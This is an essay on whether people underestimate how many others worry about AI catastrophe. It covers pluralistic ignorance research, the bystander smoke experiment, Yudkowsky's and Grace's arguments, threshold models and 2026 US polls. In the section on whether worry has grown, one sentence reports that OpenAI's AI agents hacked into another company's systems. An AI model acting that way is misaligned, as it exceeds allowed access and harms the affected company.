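# Do people underestimate how many others worry about AI catastrophe?

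## What pluralistic ignorance means and how it is measured

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge, in the same direction, what the other members privately think. Social scientists have used the idea to explain why students go along with heavier drinking than they like, and why many White Americans did the same with segregation after they had privately stopped supporting it. It may also apply to the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or lasting harm or loss of control on a comparable scale. An office worker might have this fear, never hear a colleague mention it, conclude that it is odd, and say nothing. If half the office does the same, each of them is wrong about the others, and each one's silence helps to mislead the rest.

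An office worker's own opinion about AI is a first-order belief, and her belief about her colleagues' opinions is a second-order belief. Pluralistic ignorance is an error only in second-order beliefs, so it can occur whether or not AI is dangerous. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of research across the social sciences, sets two conditions that people tend to leave out when they use the term casually. The error must be collective, so one worker misjudging her colleagues doesn't count. The group's members must also be confident in their mistaken beliefs about what the group thinks, rather than unsure.

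It is hard to tell from a survey whether a respondent holds a mistaken belief or is only guessing. Someone with no idea how many people worry about AI may well answer 50%. If 70% of people worry, that answer counts as an underestimate of 20 percentage points.

The basic way to measure pluralistic ignorance is to ask people for their own view and for their estimate of everyone else's. Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?*, a page from a social psychology course, describes comparing the actual norm (the average of the members' own attitudes) with the perceived norm (the average of what members think the group's attitude is). For a view that people either hold or don't, the perception gap is the average estimate of the share of people who hold it minus the actual share, so a negative gap means that people underestimate how common the view is.

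Measuring pluralistic ignorance requires a sample that represents the group. If people who worry about AI are more likely than others to answer a survey about it, the survey will overstate how many people worry, and respondents who guessed the true figure correctly will seem to have guessed too low.

### Two errors in one set of numbers

People who hold a view also tend to think it is more common than people who reject it do. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, and the classic demonstration is a 1977 paper by Lee Ross and colleagues. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), 504 Stanford undergraduates across three questionnaires made a choice or described themselves, then estimated what share of their peers would answer as they had. In one questionnaire, 320 students read short stories that ended in a decision, and in another, 104 imagined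 being asked to wear a sandwich board. Students who picked an option thought it was more popular than students who had rejected it did.

A group can show both false consensus and pluralistic ignorance, although the two seem like opposites because false consensus may lead people to overestimate how many others agree with them. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their estimates of others' views, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's average estimate and the truth. Both appear in this invented example of 100 people, 60 of whom worry about AI catastrophe.

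| | People | Average estimate of how many of the 100 worry |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60 | 45 |
| Not worried | 40 | 25 |
| Whole group | 100 | 37 |

People estimate on average that 37% are worried, but 60% are, so the perception gap is 37 − 60 = −23 points. Worried people estimate 45% and unworried people estimate 25%, so the false consensus effect is 45 − 25 = 20 points. Even with their higher estimate, worried people think they are in the minority.

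In general, let *s* be the share who worry, *w* the average estimate among the worried and *u* the average estimate among the rest. Then:

perception gap = *s* × *w* + (1 − *s*) × *u* − *s*

false consensus = *w* − *u*

Either quantity can be large while the other is zero. If the worried people in the example had guessed 70 and the others 45, the average guess would be 60, so the gap would be zero but the false consensus effect would be 25 points. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* makes the broader claim that errors from projecting one's own views onto others cancel out across a group, but they do so only when the overestimates balance the underestimates.

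Suppose, in a third set of guesses, that worried people guess 60, which is right, and unworried people guess 10. The average is 40 and the gap is −20, almost as large as in the table. But the worried people are right on average, so they have no mistaken belief about others' worry that would keep them quiet. A gap averaged over a whole population therefore can't show by itself that worried people feel alone. Showing that requires worried people's own estimates, which will usually be higher than everyone else's because of false consensus.

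### From Syracuse to Princeton

In 1924, the American psychologist Floyd Allport wrote about an "illusion of universality of opinions". The term pluralistic ignorance appeared in 1931 in *Students' Attitudes*, a book he wrote with his student Daniel Katz. The book drew on a survey at Syracuse University, which dismissed all classes for two hours on 10 May 1926 so that 4,248 students could fill in a questionnaire. To get frank answers, Katz and Allport asked students to use only check marks, without names or handwriting. They also had a control group of 300 students answer in their own rooms, to see whether the presence of others affected the replies.

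*A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes Katz and Allport's best-known finding as being that most White fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but voted to exclude them because they believed that most other members objected. Katz and Allport were much more guarded in their 1931 text. No more than 5% of the students would admit Black students to close social relationships. Students often attributed their exclusions to public opinion and their fraternity's reputation rather than to their own feelings. Katz and Allport took seriously the possibility that this was rationalisation, and that students were attributing their own prejudice to the group. They called their interpretations "still somewhat hypothetical". The passage where they introduce the term "pluralistic ignorance" is mostly about people who support an opinion by supposing that the majority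 shares it, which is closer to false consensus than to what the term now means.

So the founding example is weaker than its retellings suggest, and any later study can have the same weakness, because the "actual" norm is measured only by what people report about themselves. A respondent who tells a pollster that he worries about AI and that hardly anyone else does may belong to a hidden majority, or he may be overstating his worry because it makes him seem farsighted.

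Psychologists then mostly ignored the idea. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* counts 13 entries for the term in the main database of psychological literature over the following five decades. Sociologists and opinion researchers continued to study it, chiefly in work on race, where they found that White Americans overestimated how many other White Americans still supported segregation. People can also err in the liberal direction, as in a 1972 study at Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, where students thought their peers were more liberal than they were.

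The model for most later work is a set of four studies of drinking at Princeton University, which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. They asked students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student felt. According to Liu and colleagues, 132 undergraduates in the first study gave both ratings on an 11-point scale, and also marked the range in which they thought half of all students fell. On average, they rated themselves less comfortable than the average student. If the sample is representative and the answers are honest, the average self-rating is the average student's actual comfort, so any difference between the two ratings is an error in students' estimates of their peers.

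The question about the range measured how uniform students thought their peers' support for drinking was. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes students as overestimating this uniformity as well as the strength of the support. The distinction matters because a person may find it easier to dissent from a majority she thinks is divided than from one she thinks is united.

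In their second study, of 242 students, Prentice and Miller added a question about the students' friends. They also varied whether students rated themselves or others first, to check whether question order was producing the result. Students rated themselves below their friends too. This is harder to explain than a mistake about strangers, because people presumably know something about their friends.

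In their third study, Prentice and Miller followed students' attitudes over a term. The men's own attitudes moved towards the position they wrongly believed the average student held, which made that belief a little less false. The women's attitudes did not change. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* treats the men's shift as one of two ways the error can disappear. In the other, perceptions catch up with what people really think, which may be why researchers in Switzerland found pluralistic ignorance about a new and controversial issue, parenting by female couples, but not about the older one of working mothers. A single survey can't show which of the two has happened. If a later poll on AI found no perception gap, worried people might have learned that others were worried too, or they might have stopped worrying because they thought others weren't worried.

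The fourth study came closest to the question of speaking up. Liu and colleagues report that 94 students rated their attitudes to a university ban on beer kegs on a scale from 0 to 10. Students who felt further from the average scored lower on measures of social action and higher on measures of alienation. This is a correlation, and students who already felt detached from campus life might have imagined for that reason that everyone else thought differently.

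An earlier survey used a different method and found a similar result. Schroeder and Prentice describe how Perkins and Berkowitz, in 1986, asked students which of five statements about drinking best matched their own feelings, and which best matched the general campus attitude. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, and fewer than 20% chose either of the two most permissive ones, but over 60% chose one of those two for the campus. The agreement is reassuring, though "the general campus attitude" is less precise than a percentage. Students could have taken it to mean the attitude they heard most often, and described that attitude accurately.

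That ambiguity is why researchers separate descriptive norms, which concern what people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they approve of. Schroeder and Prentice place the Princeton error in the injunctive kind because students misjudged how others felt about drinking, whatever they believed about how much others drank. In *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Lütz and Wardil (2024) compare the drinking case with one in which students who are all confused by a lecture ask no questions because nobody else is asking. They class that silence as a descriptive norm. The office worker's case has something of both. She may be right that her colleagues never talk about AI catastrophe but wrong about what they think of it, so a survey has to ask what people think.

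It is uncertain how far the Princeton results apply to AI. The participants were undergraduates at one university, and the subject was something they encountered every weekend. Many people may have no settled opinion about AI catastrophe for others to misjudge.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The idea that pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet about AI contains three claims:

1. Many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.
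2. People who worry underestimate how many others do.
3. The underestimate causes them to keep quiet.

Opinion polls help show whether many people worry, though the results depend on whether pollsters name the danger and ask about it (prompted concern) or wait for people to raise it themselves (unprompted concern). But a poll of people's own views (first-order beliefs) doesn't measure what they think others believe (second-order beliefs), even if the result is lopsided. If 80% of a country worried about AI and everybody knew it, there would be no pluralistic ignorance. People can also underestimate concern when few are worried. If 10% worried and guessed that 3% did, they would be underestimating their numbers, but correcting them would only teach them that they were a slightly larger minority. Evidence from another subject doesn't settle the matter either. People in many countries underestimate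 how much others care about climate change, but AI is a newer topic and may not follow the same pattern.

Finding that people underestimate how many others worry does not show why they stay quiet. The third claim is about self-silencing, which means keeping a view to oneself because one expects others to disagree or disapprove. People also stay quiet about AI for many other reasons. They may think that nothing can be done, doubt that they understand the technology, or not want to spoil a pleasant conversation. Silence can also cause the underestimate, since people who hear nobody talk about a danger tend to conclude that few are worried about it.

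People can also stay silent about a view they know is common because they fear punishment. For example, every employee may know that the others distrust a manager, but none of them will say so. These employees are already right about each other's views, so telling them how many agree would not correct a misperception.

To test whether the underestimate itself affects behavior, researchers must change it and see what people do next. In an early attempt that grew out of the Princeton research, Schroeder and Prentice randomly assigned new students to one of two discussions, which 452 students attended during their first weeks on campus. One discussion presented data on how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, and the other covered how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students in the first discussion reported drinking significantly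 less than those in the other.

The result supports a causal role for second-order beliefs, but the study has some limitations. The follow-up reached only part of the original group and relied on students' own reports of their drinking. University officials objected to leaving any students without a discussion, so the study compared two programmes and had no untreated control group. The students also discussed the findings with the people they lived among, which gave them more than a corrected estimate. The study measured how much students drank but didn't measure whether they spoke their minds.

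## Why silence about AI danger could sustain itself

The best-known argument that people hold back about AI because everyone else does comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. He made it in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence means a system that can do more or less the full range of human intellectual work. The essay begins with ordinary fires. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, and Yudkowsky can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm that turned out to be real. Yet people leave when the alarm rings and hesitate over the smoke. He thinks this is because the alarm makes it socially safe to react. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for getting up.

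Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Smoke in a room often isn't common knowledge, because each person may have seen it without being sure that the others have, or that they would call it smoke.

Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is coming, but none that will let everyone see that it is acceptable to call AGI imminent and act accordingly. He thinks people should stop waiting for such a sign. People can always dismiss an impressive result by saying that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it showed some progress in AI, but it also showed that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped to achieve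 it two years later.

Yudkowsky also tells a story about a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky concludes that they had expressed confidence earlier largely because it sounded respectable. He may be right, but this is his own account of an argument he took part in, and the panelists may have gone quiet because the question was hard.

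His forecast about milestones has been fairly accurate. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a reference page on the idea, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems later achieved them, but no general agreement followed that AGI was near. This doesn't show that anyone was hiding their alarm, since people may have sincerely decided that these feats were poor indicators. The forecast is also about when AGI will arrive, and someone might happily tell colleagues that AGI is five years away but be embarrassed to say that it could kill them.

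### The smoke-filled room

The psychological half of the argument relies on an experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Participants filled in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors instructed to ignore it.

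Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants, and these groups matter most because nobody in them was acting. If each member had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did so in three of the eight. Only three of the 24 people reported the smoke, and only one of them did so in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant.

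Yudkowsky reads this as pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and the others are also trying to look calm.

Participants who hadn't reported the smoke gave a different account, saying they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They also said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room, which is hard to believe given the results. Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that other people's calm changes how a person interprets the smoke.

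If Yudkowsky's reading applies to AI, each person is hiding a fear that the others share, and a poll would find many worried people who each think they are alone in worrying. On the other reading, people take each other's calm as evidence that the smoke is steam, so they have no fear to hide and are right that the others aren't alarmed. Silence about AI would then reduce worry itself, and a poll would find few worried people. The Princeton men whose attitudes to drinking moved towards the supposed norm are a precedent.

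### Grace's reply

In a long reply, Katja Grace (2021), who has surveyed machine learning researchers about AI risk, tentatively grants that people act less cautiously when others are watching because they don't want to look scared, which she calls the fear shame hypothesis. But she rejects the claim that alarms are the solution and that people will keep acting this way without one.

Alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, the participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. Grace also mentions the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the store's restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish or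 pay for their meals. This evidence is thin, since the researchers never wrote up the rerun and Grace is unsure why the diners were slow to leave. Still, if people sometimes sit through an alarm, hearing one can't give everybody common knowledge that leaving is fine.

Grace thinks that fire alarms, when they do work, work in several ways. They alert people who are asleep or haven't seen the fire. They carry the authority of a school or a fire brigade, and they are painfully loud. They also give a nervous person something to cite besides her own fear. For AI, Grace's equivalent of this last effect is that bringing up a startling new system is easier than saying that AI seems scary. Each of these effects can work gradually, without a moment when everyone is suddenly free to react.

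Grace also questions whether the smoke experiment shows a bias. Three people who each doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more evidence than one person does, and may be right to stay put. People who are alone might instead be overreacting. Nobody in these experiments was in real danger, so the groups that did nothing were, in a sense, correct. Grace suspects that groups do underreact in many cases, but she doesn't think the experiment settles the question.

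It also isn't clear that people are hiding fear. In an earlier study by the same two psychologists, participants heard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they believed that four other people could hear it too. Participants who thought they were the only witness reacted, on average, in less than a third of the time. Embarrassment in front of onlookers doesn't explain this well, because the others couldn't see them. In the smoke study, people on their own noticed the smoke within a median of five seconds, while the first person in a group took 20. Latané and Darley attributed this to people avoiding looking around in company. A delay of 15 seconds can't account for minutes of inaction, but it suggests that the inaction had more than one cause.

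Grace lists many situations that feel to her like leaving the smoky room but involve no danger, such as wearing a cape in public, being the first to dance, or getting up from a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills are falling past the window. People may dislike looking odd in any way, making a scene, or implying that everyone else is wrong. Or perhaps walking out amounts to asking the others to follow, and it is humiliating when nobody does. To separate this last explanation from shame about fear, she suggests imagining that you say, as you leave, that you are just an unreasonably cautious person. Saying so should make leaving harder if the trouble is shame about fear, but easier if the trouble is that you seem to be claiming leadership. Grace's intuition is that it makes leaving easier, though nobody seems to have run the test.

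If she is right, the same pressure to conform would also silence an unworried engineer in an office full of people who think AI will end the world. Grace asked people on Twitter whether they more often feared judgment for taking too many precautions or too few, and a sizable minority said too few. Her followers aren't a representative sample of the public, but their answers suggest that the pressure can go either way.

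### Dangers people acted on without an alarm

Grace also argues from history. Small groups were already investigating damage to the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together in a laboratory) after a few of them raised concerns, and other scientists opposed those few until the end. Concern about climate change spread without a single event that made it respectable everywhere. Alarm about Covid rose and fell in waves, and people judged each other for too much caution and for too little. The bombing of Hiroshima looks more like an alarm than any of these, but Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

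These cases refute the idea that people can't act on a danger until something gives everyone permission, but they don't show that people acted soon enough. Climate change and Covid are not reassuring examples, and the list omits any danger that stayed obscure because nobody wanted to mention it first. Grace also includes AI because surveyed researchers gave a median chance of about 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, but a researcher can give that answer and then not think about the risk again.

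Instead of paralysis, Grace describes people gradually testing each other's reactions. Someone asks lightly whether anyone else can smell something. If a friend sniffs and frowns, the next remark can be more serious, and if the friend laughs, they drop the subject. She once stood in a foreign square with colleagues when there was a very loud bang. They joked about it and moved on, while she stayed worried and quietly looked it up on her phone. Grace offers this as a case in which each joke that met another joke made the concerned people less concerned. It could equally be a case of several people hiding their worry and misleading each other. She can't know what her colleagues were thinking, and most anecdotes about silence have the same problem.

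She also notices that many people broadcast their fears with no sign of shame. She guesses that embarrassment is strongest at the start, because once some people have left the building, anyone who follows has company. Concern can then become associated with one side in a dispute, so that people on that side feel embarrassed if they *don't* express it. Her remedies therefore include having people discuss a worry in pairs before they discuss it in a room, writing safety rules well before an emergency so that nobody has to look frightened when applying them, and giving people evidence they can cite.

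Only a much weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument holds up. People do respond less to ambiguous danger when others are present, and probably no single AI result will persuade everyone at once. It is plausible that they are hiding fear, but the smoke experiment can't confirm this, because they may not feel afraid or may be avoiding attention of any kind. It also doesn't follow that the silence will last until the end, because people can break it one at a time.

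### Waiting for others to worry, or for others to speak

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled crowds in which people act one at a time. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before she does it too. At that point, she begins to gain more than she loses by joining them. His standard example is a riot, which becomes less risky to join as it grows.

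A small change in one person's threshold can determine whether a whole crowd riots. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person at 0 starts a riot alone, the person at 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person, although the average willingness to riot would barely change. Anyone who judged the two crowds by their behavior would wrongly conclude that their members wanted very different things.

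In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that revolutions take everyone by surprise because people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak. He calls this preference falsification. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then collapse once the opposition appears slightly larger. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran said that Lenin told an audience only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would never see the great revolution.

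The "apparent size" of a group could mean how many people seem to hold a view or how many openly express it. With AI, these numbers can be very different. A poll showing that many people are worried could help a worried person speak up if she cares how many share her view, but probably not if she cares how many say so openly.

Suppose that 70 people in a group of 100 worry about AI catastrophe and that the other 30 never bring it up. The 70 have thresholds spread evenly from 21 to 90, with one person at each number. (All of these figures are invented.)

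In one version of the model, each worried person has a threshold and speaks once she believes that at least that many of the 100 people worry. If everyone believes that 40 people worry, those with thresholds from 21 to 40 speak, which makes 20 speakers. If a pollster then publishes the true figure of 70 and everyone believes it, those with thresholds from 21 to 70 speak, which makes 50. The remaining 20 worried people stay quiet because their thresholds are above 70.

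In the other version, each worried person speaks only once the number of people already speaking reaches her threshold. Nobody has a threshold below 21, so nobody starts. Publishing the true figure doesn't help, because all 70 can know how many of them are worried and still each be waiting for at least 21 others to speak first. If 20 people from outside the group began to speak, nobody in the group would join them. If 21 did, the person whose threshold is 21 would join, making 22 speakers, which would bring in the person whose threshold is 22, and so on until the person whose threshold is 90 had joined.

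| | Speakers if people wait for others to worry | Speakers if people wait for others to speak |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 0 |
| After a poll corrects the believed number from 40 to 70 | 50 | 0 |
| After 21 outsiders speak, with no poll | 20 | 70 |

The bottom row includes only members of the group, under the assumption that the outsiders don't change anyone's estimate of how many members worry. So a poll can end a silence that comes from underestimating how many people worry, but it may do nothing for people who know the true number and don't want to be the first to speak up.

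The silence itself could produce the belief that only 40 people worry. Suppose people start from a guess of 30 and add one for every two people they hear speaking. With 20 speakers they arrive at 40, and a belief of 40 leads exactly 20 people to speak, so both numbers stay the same. A poll would raise the number of speakers to 50. If people then forgot the poll and judged again by what they heard, the number of speakers would fall to 35, then 27, then 23, and before long to 20 again. On these assumptions, a correction lasts only as long as people remember and believe it.

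The chain reaction that the outsiders set off is fragile too. If the person with a threshold of 40 had a threshold of 41, the chain reaction would stop after 19 people joined. If the outsiders went quiet after all 70 had joined, each of the 70 would see only 69 others speaking. Those with thresholds of 70 or more would drop out, leaving 49 speakers, and the number would then fall to 28, then 7, then zero.

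With other thresholds, a group can sustain either silence or speech. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with finding that such models may have several stable outcomes. If all 70 people had a threshold of 30, nobody would start speaking, but if all of them were already speaking, nobody would have a reason to stop. Common knowledge matters because people need confidence that the others will speak too. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe a model by Michael Chwe in which each person will revolt only if enough people revolt in total, but knows the thresholds only of the people who talk to her.

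For example, three colleagues might each be willing to raise AI risk at a meeting if the other two do too. Someone emails each of them privately to say that all three feel this way. Each now knows the others are willing, but not whether they got the email, so she can't count on them to speak. If the same person tells all three together, each can expect the other two to speak, though nothing forces them to. An open letter by AI company staff can work in a similar way if the signatories learn who else is willing before their names are published. A poll that people read alone is more like the private emails, unless it is so widely reported that everyone assumes everyone else has seen it.

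A poll might also help in a way the table leaves out, by making it easier to speak. This fits Grace's point about citable evidence, since a person who quotes a survey exposes less of her own judgment to criticism. If publishing a poll lowered every threshold by 21, the thresholds would run from 0 to 69. One person would speak unprompted, the other 69 would follow, and they would all keep speaking without any outsiders. If it lowered them by 20, nobody would speak, because the lowest threshold would still be 1. So if a poll fails to move people who are waiting for others to speak, its effect may have been too small.

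These numbers are not predictions. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that popular accounts of the Arab Spring lost important parts of Granovetter's theory, and that such theories appeal partly because they are easy to simulate. He notes that people presumably respond more to those they know than to strangers in a distant city. A national poll might then be little help to an office worker who wants to know what the four people at her lunch table think. Thresholds also can't be observed, so some set of them will fit almost any outcome after the fact. The classic cases are riots and revolutions, where joining too early can mean prison or death. Someone who brings up AI catastrophe at lunch usually risks only an awkward silence, though an employee of an AI company may have more to lose.

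Real groups probably contain people of both kinds, along with people who would stay quiet whatever the numbers were. Researchers can test whether correcting people's beliefs is enough to get them talking by telling them how common their view is. If it isn't, the models give researchers reason to try a different trial, in which people first hear someone they know raise the subject.

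## Polls on how many people worry about AI catastrophe

Correcting people's beliefs about how many others worry requires knowing the true number. In September and October 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about the end of humanity, or something close to it. Their headline figures were 73%, 63% and 33%.

The highest figure appeared on 30 September in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pollsters asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The pollsters surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

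The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These shares total 63%, which press reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

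The most recent poll has the lowest figure. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The three figures count different answers, which is a likelier explanation for the 40-point gap than a swing in opinion within two weeks. The 73% includes people who are only somewhat concerned, and the 63% includes people who see a moderate risk, but the 33% leaves out everyone who saw a risk below "high". The stronger answers alone give similar figures: 38% are very concerned, 37% see a significant risk or near certainty, and 33% see a high risk. Part of that similarity may be coincidence, because concern and perceived risk are different. Someone who puts the chance of extinction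 at 5% may be very concerned without calling the risk high. Still, about a third of Americans choose a strong answer in each poll, and in the first two another quarter to a third choose a milder one.

Whether people appear to underestimate others' worry can depend on which poll figure their guesses are compared with. Suppose people guess, on average, that 50% of Americans worry about AI ending humanity. If the true share is 73%, the perception gap is −23 points, which would fit the idea that worried people feel more alone than they are. If the true share is 33%, the gap is +17 points, meaning people overestimate how many others worry. Researchers studying second-order beliefs therefore need to ask people how many others would give a particular answer to a particular question, and compare the guesses only with the share who gave that answer.

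In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A Republican would therefore be right to think that few fellow Republicans see a high risk, but wrong to think that most Trump voters dismiss the danger.

### How much a "somewhat concerned" answer means

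A survey from April 2023 suggests that the milder answers may not reflect much worry. YouGov, an online polling company, asked 1,000 US citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI, 46% were concerned (18% very and 28% somewhat). AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). But 25% were also at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine causes.

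Earlier in the survey, before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 83% were concerned about at least one of the nine named causes. At least 40% of respondents were therefore concerned about a specific cause of extinction but didn't say they were even somewhat concerned about extinction itself. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity also fears that humanity will end. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than the general event that includes it.

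Those respondents may have been sincere, since naming a danger can remind people of a fear they really have. But some of the people who told pollsters in 2026 that they were somewhat concerned about AI and human survival would probably not have said so if the question hadn't suggested it.

YouGov ran this survey partly to answer criticism of an earlier one. Earlier that month, it had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. People objected on social media that the preceding questions, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had made respondents gloomy. In the second survey, YouGov removed those questions or moved them to the end, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The share who were very or somewhat concerned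 was again 46%.

YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. The plain version got 57% support, a version that mentioned an open letter by technology leaders got 61%, and one that also mentioned the letter's critics got 60%. The context around a question made little difference in these two tests.

The answer options can make a much larger difference. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 66% of US adults thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In a YouGov survey that same month, 44% thought it was at least somewhat likely. These shares add up to 110%, so they can't both describe the same public answering the same question. The surveys used different scales and may have asked about different periods.

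In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) instead asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Half answered about 15% or more. The average was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and only 13% of people answered exactly zero. Many people who would tick "not at all likely" on a list apparently write down a number well above zero when asked for one. A journalist could use these surveys to report either that two-thirds of Americans dismiss the danger or that the average American sees a one in four chance of extinction.

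### Whether worry has grown

It is doubtful that concern rose by the full 27 points between YouGov's 46% and the 73% of September 2026, because the questions were worded differently. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, while the later question was whether future AI *could potentially threaten* human survival, which is a lower bar for concern. In May 2023, a month after YouGov's surveys, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The September 2026 figure is 12 points higher than that, but these two polls aren't directly comparable either, since civilization could collapse without everyone dying, and a person can believe in a threat without being concerned about it.

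Questions that pollsters have repeated word for word are better evidence, but they cover unease about AI in general. In Pew Research Center's (2026) late-June survey of 3,488 US adults, 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though AI agents from OpenAI had hacked into another company's systems over the summer. Fear of extinction has probably also grown since 2023, but it is unclear by how much.

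The September polls also took place during unusual news about AI, so some of the concern they measured may fade as the coverage does. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had just quit, accusing it of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the Politico survey began the next day. About half of its respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

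*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, so the worry wasn't all a product of that month.

*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, March 2026) appears from its headline to contradict these results. It describes a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". A journal had just published the study, but Guingrich and Graziano recruited their 402 participants online in June 2023, so it can't show what Americans thought in 2026. They also had about half of the participants chat with a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering.

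That result is also consistent with others from June 2023. That month, 59% of Rethink Priorities' respondents agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", a statement that many prominent AI researchers and executives had signed. But 68% also said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" or not at all. People can want governments to work on a danger without worrying about it much, and they can do either without saying that AI *will* take over the world.

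### Unease about AI in general

The largest majorities appear when pollsters don't mention catastrophe. About 85% of each party's supporters told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) that AI was at least somewhat risky for society. In March 2026, 80% of 1,397 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In a September CNN poll, three-quarters said AI's rapid growth left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited. Nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026).

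People are uneasy about AI for many reasons besides human survival. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater inequality. Extinction ranked last of the five dangers for which the poll reported figures.

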